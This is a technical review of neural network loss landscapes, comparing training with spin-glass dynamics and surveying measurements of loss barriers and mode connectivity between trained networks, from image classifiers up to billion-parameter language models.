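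With the extra polynomial, the numbers of critical points keep the same exponential growth rates, and only the factors in front change. The constants E₀, E₁, … stay the same, and critical points between −Eₖ and −Eₖ₊₁ have index at most k + 2 instead of k. This supports the analogy, because a theory of trained networks should not work only for ReLUs. It also shows a limit of the analogy, because the choice of activation function can strongly affect training and the growth rates do not reflect it.

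The Hessians of real networks also lack the semicircle of eigenvalues found in spin glasses. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, reports that the Hessians of trained deep networks consistently have a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero. It concludes that the assumptions behind the spin-glass analogy "remain unverified for practical architectures".

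In *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) found that the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues of real networks' Hessians follow the same statistics as those of random matrices, although the overall histogram of eigenvalues is not a semicircle. He used this as the starting assumption for new models of the loss, instead of assuming that the loss is a p-spin energy.

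Baskerville and colleagues also object that even if the average landscape of a network matched a spin glass exactly, its average properties might not matter for gradient methods, which run for a time far shorter than exponential in the number of weights. In the spherical model, for example, descent from a random start does not reach the layers of critical points below the threshold in any fixed time, however accurately one has counted them.

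### Training compared with a quench

Neural networks and spin glasses can also be compared by how they move, without counting critical points. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) measured how far the weights of four networks move between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t. The networks ranged from one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units to an 18-layer convolutional network, and were trained on MNIST and on sets of small colour photographs. The researchers compared the results with the spherical 3-spin model after a quench to a temperature about 18% below the model's freezing point.

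Training had three stages. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the network aged. Once the loss was close to zero, ageing stopped and the weights diffused at a rate set by the noise in the gradient.

The 3-spin model also ages without crossing barriers, but it never stops ageing and its energy settles near the threshold, whereas the networks reached almost the lowest possible loss. Displacement in the 3-spin model also plateaus for a while, as if the system were confined to a well, but the networks showed no such plateau.

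Ageing alone is not evidence of barriers. The network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, although it resembles a model proven to have no bad minima when its hidden layers are large enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

They then cut this network to 10 hidden units. Its loss levelled off well above zero, and its displacement curves looked like those of a glass. They conjectured a transition between an easy phase, where networks have more weights than needed to fit the data, and a glassy phase, where networks have too few.

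Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, tested the comparison with spin glasses using Langevin dynamics, which has a well-defined temperature. They trained about ten thousand networks with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, mostly to tell even digits from odd ones. With 60,000 training examples, networks with about 10,800 or more weights could reach almost zero loss, though not from every starting point.

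One study measured how long it takes for 10% of the weights to move by more than a small distance. If the weights had to cross barriers, this time would grow exponentially as the temperature T fell. It grew only in proportion to 1/T, as in free diffusion. In networks with too few weights or with weight decay, it stopped growing at low temperature because the remaining gradient moved the weights even without noise. Unlike networks with more than enough weights, these networks aged at low temperature.

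Kerr Winter and Janssen conclude that these networks lack the defining feature of a glass, a relaxation time that diverges. They measured the share of weights that stayed within a small distance of their earlier values. That distance was between 1/300 and 1/6,000 of the typical spread of the weights, so the measurement mainly tracks motion inside one region and does not rule out high barriers between distant regions. The share fell as t^(−0.48), close to the exponent of −½ in a standard theory of glasses. Independent random motion of the weights also gives −½, so this agreement is weak evidence for glassiness.

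Different parts of one network may also behave differently. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) simulated a multilayer model with thermal noise and found ageing and a loss that fell logarithmically, as in the random energy model. But the fifth layer, in the middle, lost its memory much faster than the ninth, near the output. A spherical p-spin model has no layers, so it cannot reproduce this difference.

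### Finding a signal among bad minima

In the 2015 mapping, the labels drop out of the loss, so random labels would give the same landscape. Real data contain a pattern to learn, and the spiked matrix-tensor model adds such a pattern to a spin glass in a simple way. The task is to recover a hidden direction σ* from a matrix and a degree-p tensor, each equal to a product of copies of σ* plus Gaussian noise. The noise variances are Δ₂ for the matrix and Δₚ for the tensor, so 1/Δ₂ and 1/Δₚ measure the signal strength.

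The loss is a mixed spin-glass energy plus two terms, −m²/(2Δ₂) and −mᵖ/(pΔₚ), that lower it as the overlap m with the hidden direction σ* grows from zero. A random starting point has an overlap close to zero, where these terms are almost flat. The landscape can still contain exponentially many minima that are uncorrelated with σ*.

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, calculated when gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, escapes them. At a critical point with no overlap with σ*, the Hessian is the usual shifted semicircle with an extra curvature of −1/Δ₂ along σ*. A single direction of this kind pushes an eigenvalue out of the semicircle only if its strength is more than half the semicircle's radius. Here that means

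1/Δ₂ > √((p − 1)/Δₚ + 1/Δ₂).

For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the condition is 1/Δ₂ > 2.

Gradient flow first approaches the threshold, where the lower edge of the semicircle is at zero. An eigenvalue that drops below the semicircle there is negative, so what would have been a minimum is a saddle with one downhill direction, which points partly towards σ*. Lower-energy minima have a semicircle that lies entirely above zero, so they can remain minima because the isolated eigenvalue can still be positive. A random start almost never lies in their basins, so they rarely trap gradient flow.

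For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, the regimes are:

| Signal strength 1/Δ₂ | Minima unrelated to the signal | Gradient flow from a random start | Best known algorithm, message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Exponentially many | Misses the signal | Finds it |
| 2.3 | Exponentially many | Finds it | Finds it |
| 2.7 | None | Finds it | Finds it |

Gradient flow succeeds at a signal strength of 2.3, even though we would expect it to fail from the number of minima. At 1.9 it fails, although message passing can recover the signal at any strength above 1.

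The formula agrees with the thresholds that *Passed & Spurious* (2019) had estimated by solving the equations of the dynamics numerically. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived it with methods from physics and call it a conjecture by rigorous standards. It also applies only to times that do not grow with the number of variables, so it does not rule out a later escape at 1.9.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

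Recent work analyses the loss itself instead of treating it as a p-spin energy. This is harder, because a loss averaged over data is not a Gaussian random function of the weights even when the inputs are Gaussian. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) avoids the problem by applying the Kac–Rice formula to a Gaussian random function whose zeros correspond to the local minima.

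*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) uses such counts for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector from the sizes of its projections without their signs. It sorts critical points by their loss and by their overlap with the true vector. To bound the number of real traps, it excludes points where moving in the direction of the true vector lowers the loss, as in the matrix-tensor model.

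Even an exact count can mislead if algorithms find atypical solutions. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026) examines a single unit whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Most of its solutions are isolated, but the best local algorithms reach rare, flat regions where solutions are connected, and the many isolated solutions don't seem to affect these algorithms.

Other researchers look for signs of a spin glass in trained networks. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, grouped trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks by similarity and found a hierarchy that they liken to the tree of near-optimal configurations in the SK model. However, their clustering method produces a tree from any data. A stricter test would check whether the distances between solutions fit a tree without distortion. *High-Dimensional Latents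 Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) applies the p-spin model to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and treats the internal variables the network computes, rather than its weights, as the spins.

Researchers still dispute the role of barriers in training, and grokking has become a test case. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the long delay before generalization to the time needed to cross a barrier. In its minimal model, weight decay creates several metastable states, and the time a network takes to escape one with low accuracy follows the Arrhenius law, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ignoring the prefactor, doubling the batch size would then square the escape time, so a wait of 1,000 steps would become about a million. The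 model also predicts higher barriers in deeper networks.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* summarises a competing account by Zhang and colleagues, who compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass. In their account, states that generalise well far outnumber states that only memorise. The network can reach the generalising states, but only slowly, because the gradient becomes weak once the training loss is low. This account does not require the delay to grow exponentially with the batch size, so training the same network at several batch sizes could distinguish the two explanations.

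## Barriers measured between trained networks

Researchers can also measure barriers in real networks without assuming that the loss resembles a spin glass. They train the same architecture twice from different random starts, then compute the loss along a path through weight space from one set of trained weights to the other. If the two sets of weights are θ₁ and θ₂, the simplest path is the straight line between them. With L for the loss, its loss barrier is

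max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] }.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, take this form from Rahim Entezari and co-authors. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use an older form from Jonathan Frankle and co-authors, which subtracts the unweighted average of the losses at the two endpoints. The two forms give the same barrier when the endpoints have equal loss.

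The barrier height that slows a noisy search is the lowest peak over all paths between two points, so the peak of any single path is only an upper bound on it. For example, the function (x² + y² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the function is 1, while the path around the circle stays at 0. A high loss on a straight line is therefore weak evidence of a barrier. Finding even one path with low loss rules out a high barrier, as long as the sampled points are close enough together to catch every spike.

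### Straight lines and curved paths

The loss usually rises very high along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Halfway between two trained VGG-16 networks, which are convolutional, the test error on CIFAR-10 was 90%, the same as guessing.

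They then looked for a curve. They kept the two trained networks fixed and added a third set of weights, θ, which bends the path:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²θ₂

Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the gradient of the loss at φ(t), and moves θ to lower that loss. An epoch usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training. The following table gives the training loss, which includes a penalty on large weights.

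| Network and data | Trained network | Highest point on the line | Highest point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

A path made of two straight segments worked nearly as well in most cases. The curves are not unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, 50 apart in weight space, ended with bends 29.6 apart.

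Garipov and colleagues also checked that their curves do more than rescale one network into another. Two ReLU networks without normalisation layers can be connected by shrinking all the weights of one to zero and then growing them into the weights of the other. Accuracy stays constant along this path except at zero, although the loss rises a lot. On the curves that Garipov and colleagues found, averaging the predictions of the network at one end and the network 40% of the way along gave as low a test error as averaging those of the two end networks, so the networks differ in more than scale.

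Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same conclusion with the nudged elastic band, a method chemists use to find the route between two states of a molecule. The method starts with a chain of points on the straight line between the two networks. Each point moves downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, because otherwise the points would slide along it towards the ends and leave the top of the barrier unsampled. The algorithm regularly respaces the points and adds new ones where the loss between two neighbours is much higher than expected from their losses.

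Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture. If one path joins networks A and B and another joins B and C, following both gives a path from A to C whose peak is the higher of the two. Nine paths from one network to the others therefore give upper bounds on the barriers between all 45 pairs. The algorithm then used its remaining time to search for a way around the path with the highest peak.

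| Network | CIFAR-10: ends | CIFAR-10: peak | CIFAR-100: ends | CIFAR-100: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 1.617 | 1.903 |
| One convolutional layer, 96 channels | 0.332 | 0.390 | 1.055 | 1.330 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.353 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.298 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 |

The loss along paths between deep networks is nearly flat compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. However, the DenseNet's loss still rises about fivefold from its value at the ends of the path.

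Draxler and colleagues conclude that the saddles get lower as networks get wider and deeper. The loss at the peak does fall, but the climb from the ends to the peak does not always shrink. On CIFAR-100 the climb is 0.19 for ResNet-20 and 0.25 for ResNet-56, and widening the one-layer network from 12 to 96 channels lowers it only from 0.29 to 0.28. These climbs are upper bounds on the true barriers, so the deeper network may have a lower path that the algorithm missed.

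In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found not just curves but multidimensional regions of low loss that contain many independently trained networks.

### Swapping hidden units

Part of a straight-line barrier comes from the way the weights are numbered. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU units:

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x)

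A network with two ReLU units computes v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x). It must output 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Network A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, network B has w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and both have v₁ = v₂ = 1. Both compute |x|, so their loss is zero. They are the same network with its units listed in a different order. Halfway between them, both w's are zero, the network outputs 0 everywhere, and the loss is 1. Renumbering B's units turns B into A and removes the barrier.

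The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! (about 10¹¹⁶⁶) ways without changing the network's function, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same ordering. Entezari and co-authors conjectured that, if two trained networks are wide enough, the units of one can almost always be reordered so that the barrier along the straight line between the networks is small.

Samuel Ainsworth and co-authors found experimental support for the conjecture. One of their methods reorders the second network's hidden units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's. For a single layer with its neighbours fixed, this is an assignment problem that a computer can solve quickly. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so the method cycles through the layers, reordering one at a time.

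Ito and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the reordering method needed ResNet-20 to be 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 to be 4 times. Kiss and colleagues found that for ResNet-20 at one or two times its usual width, the barrier stays large even after reordering. So either narrow networks have barriers that no reordering removes, or the method fails to find an order that would remove them.

Frankle and co-authors found that the barrier can also vanish when two runs start from copies of the same partly trained network, so that loss stays low along the straight line between the results. This is presumably because the units have already taken on roles that both runs keep. The same happens when people fine-tune a large pretrained model several times. *Are we Merging the Right Models? (2026)* measured barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts the changes to a few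 directions in each weight matrix. The barrier grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models.

Ito and colleagues found that, even with no reordering, the averaged network's accuracy approached that of the originals as they widened the networks. Its loss did not, which they traced to its output shrinking with depth. In very wide networks, averaging the weights roughly halves each network's signal at every layer and adds the two signals together. After ten layers, the output is about a thousandth of the sum of the two networks' outputs. The averaged network therefore picks the same class as that sum would, but with almost no confidence.

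Multiplying the output by a suitable constant restores the confidence. With this correction, the barrier between two ResNet-20s of 32 times the usual width was 0.087 without reordering and 0.173 with it. The multiplication is equivalent to enlarging the last layer's weights, so the low-loss path is not quite a straight line. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened the penalty on large weights during training.

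### Transformers and language models

Reordering units is not enough to align two trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. If the normalisation layers are suitably rewritten, one can rotate this vector, and every matrix that reads or writes it to match, without changing the network's function. Each attention head allows similar internal changes. There are infinitely many such transformations, and two training runs can differ by any of them.

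Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the line. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell from 1.69 to zero. For a small GPT-2 language model, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41. When the GPT-2 model's residual stream could be reordered but not rotated, the barrier fell only to 1.58.

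*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined this alignment with a one-bend path like Garipov's. On five text collections, the barriers between GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights were 0.18 to 0.45 along the aligned straight line and 0.01 to 0.06 along the bent path.

The largest models with published measurements are in Li and Shen (2026), *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They took pairs of public models with the same architecture and transformed both models in each pair, not just one.

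| Pair of models | Straight line | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8-billion models trained on different text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |
| ViT-Large, an image classifier | 6.47 | 0.66 |

For the language models, the barriers are increases in the average loss per token on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. A barrier of 0.18 makes perplexity, the exponential of that loss, 20% higher, and a barrier of 1.53 makes it 4.6 times as high. The OLMo and largest Pythia models are about the same size but have different barriers, so size alone does not determine the barrier.

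The small barriers make the alignment look somewhat better than it is. Along the path for the largest Pythia pair, perplexity is about 13 at both ends, 9.7 a tenth of the way along and 15.7 in the middle. Perplexity probably dips near the ends because the alignment minimises the intermediate models' loss on WikiText, which also adapts them to that text. Measured from the dip, the loss rises by 0.48 instead of 0.18.

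A merged model can lose abilities even when the barrier on WikiText is low. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia models correctly answered 84% of the science questions in SciQ. Merging them reduced this to 64% with alignment and 36% without it.

Other architectures show similar connections. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports low straight-line barriers, after reordering, in networks that send each input to a few of many subnetworks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports curved low-loss paths for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures with captions. The algorithm moves a few layers at a time towards the second network and retrains briefly after each move. Some layers stopped short of their targets, so these paths end near the second network rather than at it.

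### Why extra units remove barriers

Renumbering the units in the two-unit example removes the barrier from the measurement, but a search moving through weight space cannot renumber them. To get from A to B, w₁ must go from 1 to −1, so it must pass through 0. When w₁ = 0, the first unit outputs nothing and the second responds to only one of the two inputs, so the loss is at least ½. The loss peaks at 1 along the straight line from A to B and at exactly ½ along the best path.

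Adding a third unit removes this barrier. Draxler and colleagues describe the manoeuvre for a network that computes exclusive-or, and it works here too:

1. Set w₃ = 1 while v₃ is still 0, which changes nothing.
2. Lower v₁ to 0 while raising v₃ to 1, so that the third unit takes over from the first.
3. Move w₁ to −1, which is free because v₁ = 0.
4. Lower v₂ to 0 while raising v₁ to 1, then move w₂ to 1.
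5. Raise v₂ to 1 while lowering v₃ to 0.

The network is now B, and its loss was zero throughout.

The same idea works for two unrelated solutions if each uses at most half of the units and they use different halves. Turning down the outgoing weights of the first half while turning up those of the second makes the network output (1 − t) times the first solution's prediction plus t times the second's. If both solutions fit the data exactly, so does every blend. More generally, if the loss is a convex function of the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the loss of a blend is at most the weighted average of the two losses.

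The remaining step is to show that every solution can free up half of its units. Zhang and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two units are active on the same data points and their outgoing weights have the same sign, together they contribute a single linear function on those points, so one unit's contribution can be gradually shifted to the other without changing any prediction. After all such mergers, at most two units remain for each activation pattern possible on the data, one for each sign. With P possible patterns, at most 2P units remain, so a network with at least 4P units can always free up half of them.

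The theorem covers zero-loss solutions whose weights stay below a size limit, and it applies to training with Muon, a recent alternative to the usual gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for AdamW, the standard optimiser for large models, with a different minimum width. Earlier theorems showed that the zero-loss set of a wide enough network is connected when the weights have no size limit.

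Such theorems require far wider networks than those in the experiments. For 1,000 data points with two inputs each, there are about 2,000 patterns, so the theorem requires 8,000 units. With ten inputs, it requires about 2 × 10²² units. The theorem explains how spare units remove barriers, but not why ordinary networks have enough spare units.

### Small and tightly constrained models

Without spare units, bad minima can remain. For example, a single ReLU unit, v max(0, wx), that should output 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1 can fit only one of the two points. Fitting the second gives the global minimum, with a loss of ½, while fitting the first leaves a loss of 2. To go from the worse fit to the better one, w must pass through 0, where the unit outputs 0 and the loss is 2.5, so there is a barrier of ½. Adding a second unit with v₂ = 0 and w₂ = −1 removes the barrier, because raising v₂ from 0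 to 2 steadily lowers the loss from 2 to 0.

Draxler and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment with the same pattern. A network with three hidden units had high barriers between its minima, but the barriers disappeared when the researchers added more units.

Solutions that are disconnected from each other can all have zero loss. Zhang and colleagues construct data in d pairs of opposite points for a network with two ReLU units. To reach zero loss, one unit must fit one point from each pair and the other unit must fit the remaining points, so there are 2^d ways to assign the points. Each assignment corresponds to a separate piece of the zero-loss set. With ten pairs there are 1,024 pieces, or 512 if swapping the two units doesn't count as a different solution.

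For suitable data, the size limits that AdamW and Muon impose on the weights select different pieces of the set of global minima, and any path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution must reach a loss of at least ½. Because both solutions are global minima, this barrier does not make a global minimum hard to reach. The same is true of the barrier in the magnet whose spins all prefer to agree.

The negative perceptron is a single unit with tight constraints but a smoother set of solutions. Its N weights form a vector w of fixed length, and for each of αN random inputs x the quantity w·x/√N must be at least κ, a negative number such as −0.5. Each input therefore forbids a cap of the sphere that is smaller than a hemisphere. Two solutions can lie on opposite sides of a cap, so the shortest arc between them crosses it, but a path around it exists.

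*The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron (2023)* uses methods from physics to calculate the shape of the solution space, which resembles a star. Typical solutions lie at the tips, and the arc between two of them violates some constraints. Solutions that satisfy every constraint by a large enough margin form a core, and the arc from any of these to any typical solution violates no constraints. A zero-energy path with one bend, in the core, therefore connects any two typical solutions, much like the bent paths between image classifiers.

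As the density α grows, the margin a solution needs to be in the core approaches the largest margin that any solution has. The calculation suggests that the core eventually vanishes, but only at densities where the calculation's main approximation is wrong. Even if the core does vanish, more winding paths might still connect solutions.

*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network (2025)* finds the same star shape in networks with ReLU units and in networks whose units output only a sign. When the network has too few weights for the amount of data, straight lines no longer connect its typical solutions.

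### Minima that training does not reach

All the measurements on large networks start from two networks that training has already found. A flat path between them shows that they belong to one low region, but it doesn't show whether a lower minimum exists elsewhere, behind a barrier. In the spherical p-spin model, for example, two runs of descent that stop near the threshold energy might well have a nearly flat path between them, even though the ground state lies lower, behind extensive barriers.

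For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this gap is unimportant. If a DenseNet has a training loss of 0.0005, another minimum can lower it by at most 0.0005, since the loss cannot be negative. When the loss includes a penalty on the weights, its lowest possible value is above zero and unknown. On the curve between the two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss fell to 0.028, below the 0.04 at both ends. Training had therefore stopped above the minimum, and in this case the loss could decrease further without first increasing.

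Low barriers between aligned models show that two training runs found similar solutions, but not how close those solutions are to a global minimum. This limitation matters most for language models. The largest Pythia models have a loss of about 2.6 per token on WikiText, far from zero. Much of that loss is unavoidable because text isn't perfectly predictable, but nobody knows how much, and exact minimisation is NP-hard even for small networks.

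The path-finding methods also start with both end points known, unlike a search for the global minimum. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape (2023)* avoids choosing two end points by estimating a barrier height from how long pairs of noisy searches take to meet. It finds that barriers are generally lower in large networks than in small ones. But the searches encounter only the barriers in regions they reach, so this method too can miss a deep minimum with a narrow entrance.
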